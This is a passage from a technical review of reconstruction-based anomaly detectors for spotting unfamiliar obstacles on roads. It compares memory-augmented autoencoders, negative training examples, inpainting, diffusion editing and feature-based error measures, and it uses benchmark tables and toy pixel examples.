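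Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Divide-and-Assemble*, use striped pictures to explain how the size of the stored patterns affects what the memory can rebuild. In their example, normal pictures have diagonal stripes and the abnormal one has vertical stripes. The memory can build both from two tiny patterns, a white square and a blue one. If each stored pattern is large enough to include part of a diagonal, the memory can no longer build the vertical stripes. If the patterns are too large, the memory also fails to rebuild normal pictures whose diagonals are in slightly different places.

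Hou and colleagues divide the feature maps into a grid of blocks and store whole blocks as memory slots. They tested this on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of industrial products and materials, some with small defects.

| Blocks along each side | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.716 |
| 2 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.821 |
| 8 | 0.845 |
| 16 | 0.813 |

A plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.794, and Hou and colleagues' reimplementation of MemAE reached 0.802, so the best grid added far more than the original memory did. However, Hou and colleagues chose that grid by its test performance, and with the wrong block size, the model did worse with memory than without it.

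The gains also varied between materials. The block memory raised the AUROC from 0.411 to 0.671 on carpet but only from 0.615 to 0.628 on leather, and it lowered the AUROC from 0.565 to 0.552 on metal nuts. Rough asphalt is probably more like carpet and leather than like a centred bottle, one of the objects on which the method did best.

Larger blocks are harder to use on roads because they have many more normal appearances. An 8 by 8 grid divides an image of 320 by 192 pixels into blocks of 40 by 24 pixels. Each block covers 15 positions in the code of the highway autoencoder that Mosin and colleagues tested. If each position had only three normal appearances, a block could have up to 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, normal appearances. Most of these would never occur on a real road, but a lane marking can cross a block at any height and angle, and Hou and colleagues' memory had only 500 slots at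 each scale.

### Ten slots and thirteen scenes

Park, Noh and Ham (2020), in *Learning Memory-guided Normality for Anomaly Detection*, went the other way and reduced the memory to ten slots. With so few, each slot has to represent a distinct pattern, so they added two terms to the training loss. If q is the code at one position, p₁ the nearest slot and p₂ the second nearest, the terms are

compactness = ‖q − p₁‖

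separateness = max(0, ‖q − p₁‖ − ‖q − p₂‖ + a)

The first loss term pulls each code towards its nearest slot. On its own, this would let all the slots drift together, so the second term penalises any code whose distances to its nearest and second-nearest slots differ by less than the margin a. Park and colleagues also added the distance between the code and its nearest slot to the anomaly score, so the score depends partly on the code itself.

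The memory module contributed little without these additions. On UCSD-Ped2, the module alone raised the reconstruction model's AUROC from 0.864 to 0.869. Adding the separateness term brought it to 0.893, and the complete method scored 0.902.

The complete method also updates its memory slots during use to adapt to changes in lighting. It skips any frame whose reconstruction error is above a threshold, to avoid storing anomalies. On a road, this safeguard would fail if the network reconstructed a novel object well, such as a dark tyre. The frame's error would be low, and the update would add the tyre's features to the memory of normal patterns.

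Stephen and Menon (2021), in *Re Learning Memory Guided Normality for Anomaly Detection*, tried to reproduce these results. The table compares the AUROCs of the reconstruction models under the settings Park and colleagues recommended.

| Test | Park, no memory | Park, memory | Stephen and Menon, no memory | Stephen and Menon, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD-Ped2 | 0.864 | 0.902 | 0.885 | 0.873 |
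| CUHK Avenue | 0.806 | 0.828 | 0.811 | 0.831 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.658 | 0.698 | 0.677 | 0.641 |

The memory helped in only one of the three reproduced tests. It did the most harm on ShanghaiTech, whose videos come from 13 places. Stephen and Menon found that every code in the ShanghaiTech videos had the same nearest slot, while the network used six of the ten slots on UCSD-Ped2 and nine on Avenue. With one slot in use, the memory gives the decoder the same information whether the frame is normal or not.

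Stephen and Menon then added a training term that pushed the network to use all ten slots equally. This raised the AUROC on ShanghaiTech from 0.641 to 0.711, above that of the model without a memory. They had also switched off the updates during use, so the new term may not account for the whole gain. They call the fix "not ideal". Equal use is also an odd target for roads, since plain asphalt is far more common than a tunnel entrance.

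Thirteen fixed views were therefore enough to disrupt a ten-slot memory, and a road camera sees far more variety. A larger memory avoids forcing different scenes into one slot, but it also gives the decoder more normal parts that it can combine to reconstruct a new object. Gong and colleagues found that MemAE's performance on UCSD-Ped2 hardly depended on the number of slots once there were enough, but UCSD-Ped2 has little variety, so this result doesn't show whether the same is true for roads.

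### Paths around the memory

A memory limits reconstruction only if all the information has to pass through it. In Park and colleagues' design, the decoder receives the encoder's original code as well as the mixture of memory slots, so it can learn to reconstruct the image from the code without using the memory. MemAE prevents this by passing only the mixture to the decoder.

Skip connections can also let image detail bypass the memory. Park and colleagues removed them from their reconstruction model because the network might learn to copy its input, but kept them in a second model, which predicts the next video frame from the previous four. Stephen and Menon replaced the second model's latent code and all but the first skip connection with zeros, ones or random numbers, and the output looked the same. The first skip connection had supplied the picture, and the memory had no visible effect.

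Liu, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection Framework via Memory-Augmented Flow Reconstruction*, compared several arrangements of memories and skip connections, each trained only on handwritten 2s:

- MemAE, with one memory at the bottleneck, reconstructed 2s well but also reconstructed 3s and 7s.
- With a memory at every level of the decoder, the network turned every digit into a blurry 2.
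- With skip connections at every level, it reproduced every digit clearly, with or without the extra memories.
- With memories and skip connections added in pairs, but no skip connection at the outermost level, it drew clear 2s and pulled the other digits towards a 2.

The first result contradicts what Gong and colleagues' examples suggest, in which MemAE replaced unfamiliar digits with familiar ones. A 3 and a 7 share strokes with a 2, so even a memory trained on a single digit contained enough to reconstruct them. The last arrangement worked best, and it also did well on UCSD-Ped2, where Liu and colleagues reconstructed optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames, instead of the image. The AUROC was 0.963 with one memory, 0.978 with two and 0.988 with three.

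Hou and colleagues likewise put a block memory in every skip connection. Plain skip connections lowered their autoencoder's AUROC on MVTec AD from 0.794 to 0.736, while the version with memories reached 0.845. This design is more promising than a single memory at the bottleneck for a highway autoencoder that relies on skip connections to redraw foliage and lane markings. Neither group tested it on camera images of roads.

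### The price in ordinary images

Bouman and Heskes accept that a memory can limit reconstruction far from the training data, but object that it severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct anything and makes training considerably more complex. They give no measurements for this. The blurry 2s are one example of weaker reconstruction, and Hou and colleagues show another. MemAE could redraw neither the defects nor some normal regions when their encoder shrank the image 16-fold in each direction, but it redrew both perfectly when the encoder shrank the image only twofold.

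*Video Anomaly Detection with Semantics-Aware Information Bottleneck* (2025) replaced its own filtering module with memories of 256 slots and compared the anomaly scores over the course of a video. The memory version did worse, giving higher scores to the normal frames at the start and lower scores to the abnormal ones later. Because the comparison covers a single video, chosen to illustrate the filtering module, it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

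A higher error on normal images doesn't necessarily make detection worse. MemAE's AUROCs rose even though its memory limited the information available for reconstruction. But a memory raises the error most on normal content that its slots cover poorly, which on a road means rare but harmless things such as patched asphalt or an unusual bridge.

### Memory modules in driving video

In *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues adapted Liu and colleagues' method to a car's front camera and named the result HF²-VAD_AD. An object detector finds the vehicles in each frame, and the system crops each one to 32 by 32 pixels. An autoencoder with several memories reconstructs the crop's optical flow. A second network uses the reconstructed flow and the current image to predict how the vehicle will look in the next frame. The anomaly score combines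 the reconstruction and prediction errors.

The training data contained over 30,000 frames of normal driving in four cities, simulated in CARLA. The test used 13 scenarios from the simulated benchmark AnoVox, in which the car follows another vehicle that sometimes brakes suddenly, so the novelty was a manoeuvre by a familiar kind of object. The table gives the AUROC per frame for the complete system, first with boxes from the object detector and then with the correct boxes from the simulator.

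| Setting | Detected boxes | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 0.670 | 0.791 |
| City, sunshine | 0.680 | 0.807 |
| City, rain | 0.697 | 0.741 |
| Highway, sunshine | 0.572 | 0.748 |
| Highway, rain | 0.766 | 0.917 |

With only 13 scenarios, the differences between settings may be due to chance. The effect of imperfect boxes is clearer, since they worsen the results in every row. Even in the highway scenarios with rain, which had the highest figure, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal pixels would also have flagged 99% of the normal ones.

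Bogdoll and colleagues did not test an ordinary autoencoder in place of the memory autoencoder, so the benefit of the memories remains unmeasured. Used alone with correct boxes, the memory autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.675. After the researchers trained both networks together, the prediction error alone reached 0.692 and the flow error alone reached 0.791, slightly more than the two errors combined in the chosen proportions. Flow reconstruction was therefore the more useful part.

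The system often gave high scores to a vehicle ahead that was simply turning, probably because the training data contained few turns directly in front of the car. It also missed a vehicle in heavy rain, because the object detector failed to find it and left nothing to score, and overlooked a truck in another scene.

These misses show why the system could not serve as an alarm for new objects. It gives every pixel outside a vehicle's box a score of zero. The object detector would draw a box around a crate or a fallen tyre only if it mistook it for a vehicle, so the object would normally never reach the memories.

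The closest recent result on unfamiliar objects comes from agriculture. In *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers*, Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues (2026) built an obstacle detector for a weeding rover whose laser scanner, mounted 80 cm above the ground, cannot detect anything lower. Their model reconstructs a pretrained network's features instead of pixels. On rapeseed images, it detected whether an obstacle was present with an AUROC of 0.973, and a lighter version needed only 14 milliseconds per frame.

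The memory here, however, is a queue of codes from the most recent frames rather than a permanent set of normal patterns. The queue helps the network account for the rover's own movement, but an obstacle that stays in view for several frames enters it too, which could make that obstacle easier to reconstruct. The result is encouraging for moving cameras, but it doesn't show that stored normal patterns would stop an autoencoder from rebuilding a new object. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured that on a road.

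## Negative training examples and filling in hidden patches

A memory module limits what the decoder receives, but training still does not penalize the network for reconstructing a crate accurately. Engineers can add such a penalty with negative examples, which are images the network must learn to reconstruct badly. They can also prevent copying by hiding part of the image and having a network fill it in from the surroundings.

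### Raising the error on purpose

Munawar and colleagues called their version of this penalty negative learning. Training begins with a pass through the normal images x, in which gradient descent lowers the usual squared error:

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The algorithm then takes a smaller set of unwanted images y and moves the same weights in the opposite direction, which raises

Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

These two phases alternate until training ends. Unwanted images are usually scarce, so several negative passes can follow each positive one.

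In a trial on handwritten digits, the unwanted images were 3s and 5s. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the other eight digits reconstructed both fairly accurately. With negative learning, the autoencoder turned them into the nearest permitted shapes but still reconstructed 8s and 6s well, even though these contain much the same strokes. It also failed to reconstruct random shapes that had not been used as negatives, which suggests the effect can extend beyond the chosen negatives, although the paper shows this only in a few pictures.

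For the road test, Munawar and colleagues cut 24,800 grey patches of 32 by 32 pixels from a dashcam video of a Japanese highway, leaving out featureless ones. They used 500 photographs from CIFAR-10 as negative examples, and they trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest. With ordinary training, the AUROC stayed near 0.875, because as the network got better at reconstructing the road, it also got better at reconstructing the photographs. With negative learning, the AUROC reached about 0.96.

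The test is easier than it looks because the roughly 150 test anomalies came from CIFAR-10, as did the negatives. A network that had only learned to reconstruct CIFAR-10 photographs badly would have scored well. These photographs also fill the whole patch with an animal or a vehicle, whereas distant debris would leave most of the patch as ordinary asphalt. The researchers tuned the amount of negative learning by AUROC but did not state which images they used to measure it.

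A second experiment used roadside scenery as negatives, again for both training and testing. The AUROC was 0.964, compared with 0.833 for a support vector machine trained to separate the same two groups of patches. The experiment did not include an ordinary autoencoder, so it doesn't show how much the negative phase added.

Negative learning can also become unstable. *Autoencoding Binary Classifiers for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that the reconstruction error cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so training can concentrate on raising the error on negatives. Suppose the error is 0.0010 on road and 5.0 on negatives. Halving the road error improves the combined objective by 0.0005, while raising the negatives' error to 5.1 improves it by 0.1, or 200 times as much. The paper instead treats e^(−E) as the probability that an input with error E is normal. The loss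 is then E for a normal image and −log(1 − e^(−E)) for a negative one. With this loss, raising the negatives' error from 5.0 to 5.1 gains only about 0.0006, close to the 0.0005 gained by halving the road error.

Munawar and colleagues add the condition that normal data must occupy a confined part of the space of images. They expect the method to fail if CIFAR-10 photographs are the normal class and road patches are the anomalies. Patches of asphalt meet this condition much better than full street scenes do.

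### Everything except road as a negative

Vojir extended the idea to street scenes with JSR-Net, which learns to reconstruct only the road. Its encoder is the frozen first part of a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or building. A bottleneck of four feature maps follows, then a decoder that produces the image. The network uses an error based on structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, instead of squared error.

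If e is that error at a pixel, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, the reconstruction loss is

L = mean over road pixels of max(0, e − ξ) + mean over all other pixels of max(0, 1 − e − ξ)

The small constant ξ, set to 0.001, stops training from pushing the error all the way to zero. Because e has an upper limit, the negative term can't grow without bound.

JSR-Net treats ordinary cars, pedestrians, buildings and sky as negatives, although these are familiar. To add negatives on the road itself, the training program generates up to ten random polygons per image, fills them with pieces of the non-road scenery or with a noisy random colour, and pastes them onto the road. Without these patches, the network could learn to classify everything in the lower part of the image as road.

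A small trained module then combines the error map with the segmentation network's scores for 19 known classes and outputs an anomaly score for each pixel. Combining them helps because the segmentation network can recognize road but often confidently classifies a small object on it as road.

Vojir trained everything on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photographs of European streets, and tested it on other datasets, counting only pixels in the road area. The table compares JSR-Net, using the better of two segmentation networks, with Creusot and Munawar's compressive highway network. It gives false positive rates at a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels.

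| Test set | Average precision, JSR-Net | False positive rate, JSR-Net | Average precision, highway network | False positive rate, highway network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.780 | 4.1% | 0.131 | 85.3% |
| Road Anomaly | 0.944 | 9.2% | 0.477 | 91.3% |
| Road Obstacles | 0.840 | 0.4% | 0.177 | 87.2% |

These are far better results than any pixel autoencoder trained on normal images alone has achieved on comparable photographs. But it is doubtful how much of the gain comes from reconstruction. Vojir removed parts of the system in turn and averaged the results over four test sets, using the weaker segmentation network:

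| Version | Average precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network alone | 0.319 | 71.5% |
| Reconstruction error alone | 0.622 | 19.4% |
| Trained coupling, no reconstruction loss | 0.791 | 4.9% |
| Complete JSR-Net | 0.829 | 5.1% |
| Complete, without pasted polygons | 0.609 | 11.5% |

JSR-Net performed nearly as well when trained without a reconstruction loss, even though nothing then required the decoder's output to resemble the road. Leaving out the pasted polygons reduced performance much more. JSR-Net therefore seems to work largely as a classifier trained on those polygons, with reconstruction as a useful extra input.

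The method still raised false alarms on long cracks and lane markings, and did worse on images with strong compression or a dirty windscreen. These are ordinary road conditions, so the higher reconstruction error on new objects came with some increase in error on normal roads.

### Artificial anomalies with a clean target

Pasted objects can also serve without any instruction to raise the error. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies*, give the network a damaged image and ask it to return the undamaged original. If x is the normal image, x̃ the damaged one and f the autoencoder, the loss is

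‖f(x̃) − x‖²

This loss has a minimum of zero, so it avoids the runaway errors of negative learning. It also penalizes copying. Suppose a toy strip of plain asphalt is 0.40 throughout, and a crate pasted over its middle two pixels changes them to 0.70. A network that copies its input has a training error of 0.045 on this strip. If one strip in five contains such a crate, the network's average error is 0.009, whereas under ordinary training it would be zero.

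Astrid and colleagues worked with surveillance video and damaged a fifth of the training sequences. They used two methods and trained a separate network with each. The first method pasted in a patch from CIFAR-100, moved it from frame to frame, and softened its borders so that the network couldn't rely on sharp edges. The second skipped frames, so that people seemed to move too fast. The table gives the AUROC for each network, along with the published scores of MemAE, which has a similar architecture.

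| Test | Ordinary training | Pasted patches | Skipped frames | MemAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD-Ped2 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.965 | 0.941 |
| CUHK Avenue | 0.815 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.713 | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.712 |

Both methods improved detection without visibly spoiling the normal parts of the picture. In one frame, the reconstruction showed background in place of a backpack thrown into the air, as intended. On two of the three tests, the larger gain came from skipped frames, which imitate unusual movement. The smaller gains from pasted patches are more relevant to road objects, because a crate lying on the road doesn't move. Both networks missed a thin bicycle. The researchers also rescaled the scores within each video, as Gong and colleagues had done for MemAE.

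*Synthetic Temporal Anomaly Guided End-to-End Video Anomaly Detection* (2021) trains the network to increase its loss on fake anomalies instead of repairing them. With either objective, the fakes may not resemble what the camera eventually records. *Video Anomaly Detection via Spatio-Temporal Pseudo-Anomaly Generation* (2023) argues that every generator of fake anomalies has built-in biases, because the set of real anomalies is unlimited. It adds that some normal behaviour is rare and so poorly represented in training, which adding fake anomalies cannot fix.

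### Correction as projection

Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, offers a theory of why training on artificial damage can carry over to real defects. Normal images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. An ideal detector would leave every image on this surface unchanged and move every other image onto it:

f(x) = x if and only if x is normal

Ordinary training teaches the network only to leave normal images unchanged. Correction training also teaches it to change abnormal ones. Bauer wants the network to change as few pixels as possible, so that the difference between input and output marks only the defect.

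The training loss gives the damaged region and the rest of the image equal weight:

loss = ½ · (mean squared error outside the damage) + ½ · (mean squared error inside it)

A crate of 20 by 20 pixels, which a plain average over the frame dilutes, would therefore account for half the weight.

Bauer proves that, with enough capacity, the best possible network leaves undamaged pixels unchanged and replaces each damaged pixel with its average value over all normal images that match the undamaged surroundings. If the surroundings of a damaged patch fit asphalt with a pixel value of 0.40 and a lane marking of 0.90 equally well, the network outputs the average, 0.65. A crate of 0.70 there would have a squared error of only 0.0025 per pixel. Bauer expects such averaging to matter little in practice, but it is more likely with road markings than with the industrial products in the tests.

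The proof covers only the kinds of damage used in training. Bauer argues that the network should also correct real defects. Neighbouring pixels in natural images can be predicted from one another, convolutional layers learn these local relations and apply them across the whole image, and restoring them lowers the loss. The network should therefore learn to bring images closer to normal, whatever the damage looks like. Running the output through the network again can bring it closer still.

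Experiments on industrial photographs support this. Bauer's modified U-Net, trained on normal images with texture pictures blended in, reached an image-level AUROC of 0.999 on MVTec AD and 0.985 on VisA, another set of product photographs. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.630 and 0.549. U-Nets normally include skip connections, and the method requires no bottleneck. With a suitable training objective, a network with ample capacity to copy its input can still learn to repair anomalies.

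Bauer trained a separate network for each product category and, where necessary, first removed cluttered backgrounds from the VisA images. Neither step is possible with road camera images. The theory also does not cover objects that look locally normal but are in the wrong place. A normal-looking wheel lying in the lane might be such an object if the training images contain many wheels.

### Negatives that the network finds for itself

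Negative examples would be more useful if they showed what a particular autoencoder wrongly reconstructs. This is the idea behind the normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues, which turns the reconstruction error E into a probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x) / T) / Ω

T is a constant called the temperature, and Ω is the sum of the numerator over all possible images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An image with low error gets a high probability. Since the total is fixed, giving more probability to images of tyres leaves less for images of road.

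Suppose only three images exist, showing road, a tyre and a crate, and T is 1. The road and the tyre each have an error of 0.1, and the crate has an error of 2. The road then gets a probability of 0.47, the tyre 0.47 and the crate 0.07. If the training data contain only road, raising the tyre's error increases the likelihood of the data. At an error of 3, the tyre's probability drops to 0.05 and the road's rises to 0.83, although the network reconstructs the road no better than before.

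With real images, Ω is far too large to compute. But the direction in which to change the weights depends only on two averages:

change in loss = average change of E on training images − average change of E on images drawn from p

The algorithm draws images from the network's own distribution, most of which the network reconstructs well. It raises the reconstruction error on these images and lowers it on the training images. When the two groups become indistinguishable, the two effects cancel out.

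Sampling those images is the hard part. Yoon and colleagues start with a random code, search for codes whose decoded images have low errors, and then refine the images pixel by pixel, adding a little noise at each step. A common shortcut starts from the training images instead, but it finds negatives only near normal data. In tests that left out one digit at a time, the average AUROC was 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder, 0.679 with negatives found near the training data, and 0.955 with the search through codes.

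The hardest cases improved the most. When 9 was the novel digit, the AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.934. For a network trained on small colour photographs, it rose from 0.175 to 0.920 on house numbers and from 0.006 to 0.963 on plain grey images. Yoon and colleagues chose their settings using a different set of unfamiliar images from the ones they tested on, which makes these gains more credible than Munawar and colleagues' highway result.

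However, the images were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and each training step needs its own search. A 320 by 192 road frame has 60 times as many pixels. No test on road images shows whether the search would find the objects that matter or mostly odd textures that no camera records.

Training can also fail because it minimises the difference between the errors on real and drawn images. This difference can be zero even if the drawn images look nothing like the data, as long as the network reconstructs both equally well. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* reports numerical instability and a failure mode in which such networks still reconstruct outliers. It replaces the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other, which stays large as long as the drawn examples are far from the data. This made training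 stable on simulated particle jets, but those are also very different from camera images.

### Hiding the object

Inpainting fills in a missing part of a picture from what surrounds it. A detector can hide a patch of road, have a network fill it in, and compare the result with the real patch. If the hidden patch covers the whole object, the network cannot copy the object into its output because it never receives those pixels.

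Filling in hidden patches has a benefit and a drawback, which the toy strips illustrate. Suppose the detector hides the middle two pixels of a strip and fills them with the average of the outer two.

| Strip | Input | Filled in | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale crate | 0.40, 0.70, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.045 |
| Black tyre | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.045 |
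| Lane marking | 0.40, 0.90, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.125 |
| Side of a lorry | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0 |

The tyre that the autoencoder missed now stands out as clearly as the crate. But the harmless marking has the highest error of all. The lorry has none, because it extends into the visible pixels, so the hidden patch is filled in with the lorry's own colour.

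Lis and colleagues built a full detector on this principle. Their system hides 200 by 200 pixel squares, each centered in a 400 by 400 region that provides context, and fills in only the road area. It uses a general-purpose filling network that was trained on a large collection of scenes and not adapted to roads. The network can continue the texture of an unfamiliar surface, and in one example it preserved the shadows of trees.

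When a square covers only part of an obstacle, the network uses the visible part to reconstruct the hidden part. To reduce this problem, neighbouring squares overlap by 70%, with a step of 60 pixels, so each pixel gets about 11 different fillings. The system averages these, giving more weight to squares centred near the pixel. The overlap makes it likely that at least one square covers a small obstacle completely, but traces of the obstacle from the other squares can remain in the average.

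### A learned comparison

Even on an empty road, the filled-in image never matches the original exactly. Lis and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the discrepancy network, to identify which differences indicate obstacles. It receives both images, extracts features from each and outputs an obstacle score for every pixel. For training, they cut people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs out of Cityscapes and pasted them onto the road as small fake obstacles. They also blurred the images and added noise so that the network wouldn't react to every rough surface or to the sharp edges of the cut-outs.

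On Lis and colleagues' own daylight photographs, the detector's average precision was 0.847 when an ordinary segmentation network marked out the road. On a benchmark drawn from Lost and Found it was 0.848, rising to 0.913 when the detector received the correct road outline. The detector searches for obstacles only inside that outline. In one image, the segmentation network classified an obstacle near a vehicle's shadow as background, so the detector never examined it. Lis and colleagues argue that this is safe because the car will not plan a path through an area it doesn't recognise as road.

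They also retrained the system with parts missing. The table gives the average precision.

| Version | Own daylight images | Lost and Found benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.848 |
| No inpainting, two copies of the photograph | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| No discrepancy network, pixel differences only | 0.153 | 0.231 |

Hiding patches of the road and filling them in improved the average precision by only 0.02 to 0.03. The discrepancy network had no differences to find when given two identical copies of the photograph, so it must have learned to recognise obstacles directly. Inpainting combined with a plain pixel difference, the version closest to a reconstruction error, failed badly. As with JSR-Net, most of the performance came from training a network on pasted objects.

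A later detector supports the same point more strongly. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2022) dropped inpainting and trained a network to mark obstacles directly, using pasted objects sized to suit their distance from the camera. The table compares it with the earlier methods as they stood in early 2023. RoadObstacle21 is a benchmark with more varied objects and roads. The F1 score counts whole obstacles instead of pixels, and is low if a detector misses many obstacles or raises many false alarms.

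| Method | Average precision, RoadObstacle21 | F1, RoadObstacle21 | Average precision, Lost and Found | F1, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | 0.281 | 0.110 | 0.742 | 0.360 |
| Inpainting with discrepancy network | 0.541 | 0.360 | 0.829 | 0.523 |
| Direct detection with pasted objects | 0.752 | 0.671 | 0.874 | 0.686 |

JSR-Net and the inpainting method both did much worse on RoadObstacle21 than on Lost and Found, whose streets resemble the Cityscapes training images. JSR-Net's drop was especially steep, which suggests it had learned what particular roads look like. Inpainting takes the texture from the scene itself, which may be its main advantage.

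### Markings and large objects

The false alarms in the toy table also occur on real roads. A network can extend a solid line through a hidden square because the line enters on one side and leaves on the other. It cannot predict where a dashed line breaks, or that the square contains an arrow or a word. Lis and colleagues say markings and texture are the main reasons a simple pixel difference gives false positives. The discrepancy network can learn to ignore such errors, but only if its training images contain similar ones.

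Unfamiliar weather also causes errors. In 55 photographs taken during snowfall, flakes in the air could set off the detector, and drops on the lens hid parts of the road. Average precision fell from 0.847 to 0.553, although the best competing method reached only 0.192. Blurring the images and adding noise, which helped on rough roads in daylight, made results worse in the snow.

Large objects cause misses instead. An object's width in pixels equals the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a crate one metre wide covers 100 pixels at 20 metres and 200 at 10 metres, where it fills the 200-pixel hidden square. The car would probably have detected the crate earlier. But a fallen trailer 2.5 metres wide fills the square at 25 metres, and at highway speed the car needs to detect it long before that. Even at 25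 metres, the square hides the whole trailer only if the two line up almost exactly. Otherwise, part of the trailer stays visible as context.

Larger squares would help with the trailer but would hide more of the road, so the network would have to guess longer stretches of markings. Lis and colleagues suggest adapting the size of the square to perspective. Vojir cites the fixed window as a reason to prefer JSR-Net, which avoids the problem of objects larger than the window by processing the whole image at once.

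### Removing anomalies with a diffusion model

A newer method edits the whole image without hiding anything. Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in many small steps and can create new images by starting from pure noise. They trained it on off-road scenes of vegetation, ground and sky, without any negative examples. At each step, they also nudge the emerging picture towards the camera image. The result should follow the distribution

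p(edited | input) ∝ q(edited) · exp(−λ · ‖edited − input‖²)

where q is the distribution of normal scenes. The first factor favours images that look like the training data, and the second favours images close to the input. In their examples, the model blended a vehicle into the dirt behind it, removed people and covered a building with moss.

Because the anomaly remains visible to the model, this method does not rule out copying as inpainting does. If the constant λ is too large, the edited image still reproduces the anomaly, and if it is too small, the model can also redraw ordinary ground.

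Reconstruction slightly changes even ordinary ground, so subtracting the reconstructed image from the original pixel by pixel gives very noisy results. Jiang and colleagues instead compare features from a pretrained vision network and average the differences within segments found by another network. They tested this on two off-road datasets, RUGD and RELLIS, treating vehicles, buildings and people as anomalies. The table gives the average precision.

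| Method | RUGD | RELLIS |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion editing, pixel comparison | 0.302 | 0.144 |
| Diffusion editing, feature comparison | 0.709 | 0.568 |
| Nearest stored training features, no editing | 0.705 | 0.536 |

The method in the last row measures how far each pixel's features lie from 50,000 stored examples of normal features. It needs no edited image, yet it came within 0.004 of the diffusion method on RUGD and 0.032 on RELLIS. On RUGD, it had a higher F1 score, the paper's other measure, at 0.629 against 0.599. The paper states that its method beats every alternative on both datasets, but this is true only when the better of two variants is chosen for each score.

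The editing is also slow. It takes about 18 seconds per image, or 1.8 seconds with a faster sampling method that loses a little accuracy. A robot moving at 5 metres per second would travel 90 metres in 18 seconds, or 9 metres in 1.8 seconds.

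## Comparing an image with its reconstruction by learned features

Jiang and colleagues got far better anomaly maps from the same edited images when they compared the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels. An engineer can make this change with any autoencoder without retraining it, because only the measure of difference changes.

### Pixels, structure and features

A perceptual distance passes the input and the output through a trained network, usually an image classifier, and compares the activations at several layers. If layer l computes Nₗ features φₗ(x) from an image x, and wₗ is the weight of that layer, the distance is

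d(x, x̂) = Σₗ wₗ · (1/Nₗ) · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x̂)‖²

The last term is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of features. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns such as wheels. If the pixels are used as the only layer, the formula gives the ordinary mean squared error. The best-known version is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), whose weights come from people's judgements of which images look alike. Some road detectors sum absolute differences instead of squared differences.

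The structural similarity index, or SSIM, needs no trained network. Chen and colleagues compute it for patches of 11 by 11 pixels. For a patch x and its reconstruction y,

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means the patches are identical.

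Suppose a strip of eight pixels shows a grey car (0.46) on grey asphalt (0.40):

0.40, 0.40, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.40, 0.40

An autoencoder gets the colours right but blurs the edges:

0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42, 0.40

The table compares this output with three others. The last column gives the mean squared difference between the input and the output in one simple feature, the change in brightness from each pixel to the next.

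| Output | Mean squared error | SSIM | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with blurred edges | 0.0002 | 0.91 | 0.0007 |
| Plain asphalt, no car | 0.0018 | 0.50 | 0.0010 |
| Sharp car, every pixel 0.04 too bright | 0.0016 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Exact copy | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Blurring the car produces only a ninth of the pixel error that erasing it would, but about two-thirds of the error in the steps. The pixel error is also high when the whole strip is slightly too bright, a flaw that could also affect empty road and cause a false alarm. SSIM barely changes with the brightness, but it doesn't change much with the blur either. Because there is so little contrast between car and road, the constant c₂ (0.0009 here, a common choice) is as large as the variance of the input and pulls the score towards 1.

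Chen and colleagues show the same effect on a real road image. They added noise to one copy and brightened another until both had nearly the same mean squared error, 91.7 and 90.6. The SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy copy and 0.98 for the brightened copy.

A feature comparison helps only if the autoencoder blurs novel objects more than familiar ones. If it blurred a white lane marking of 0.90 in the same way as the car, the difference in steps would be about 0.048, nearly 70 times the car's, because the marking contrasts more with the road. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* reports that autoencoders tend to return a lower-quality version of any input. For such a network, a perceptual distance would mostly measure how much fine detail the scene has.

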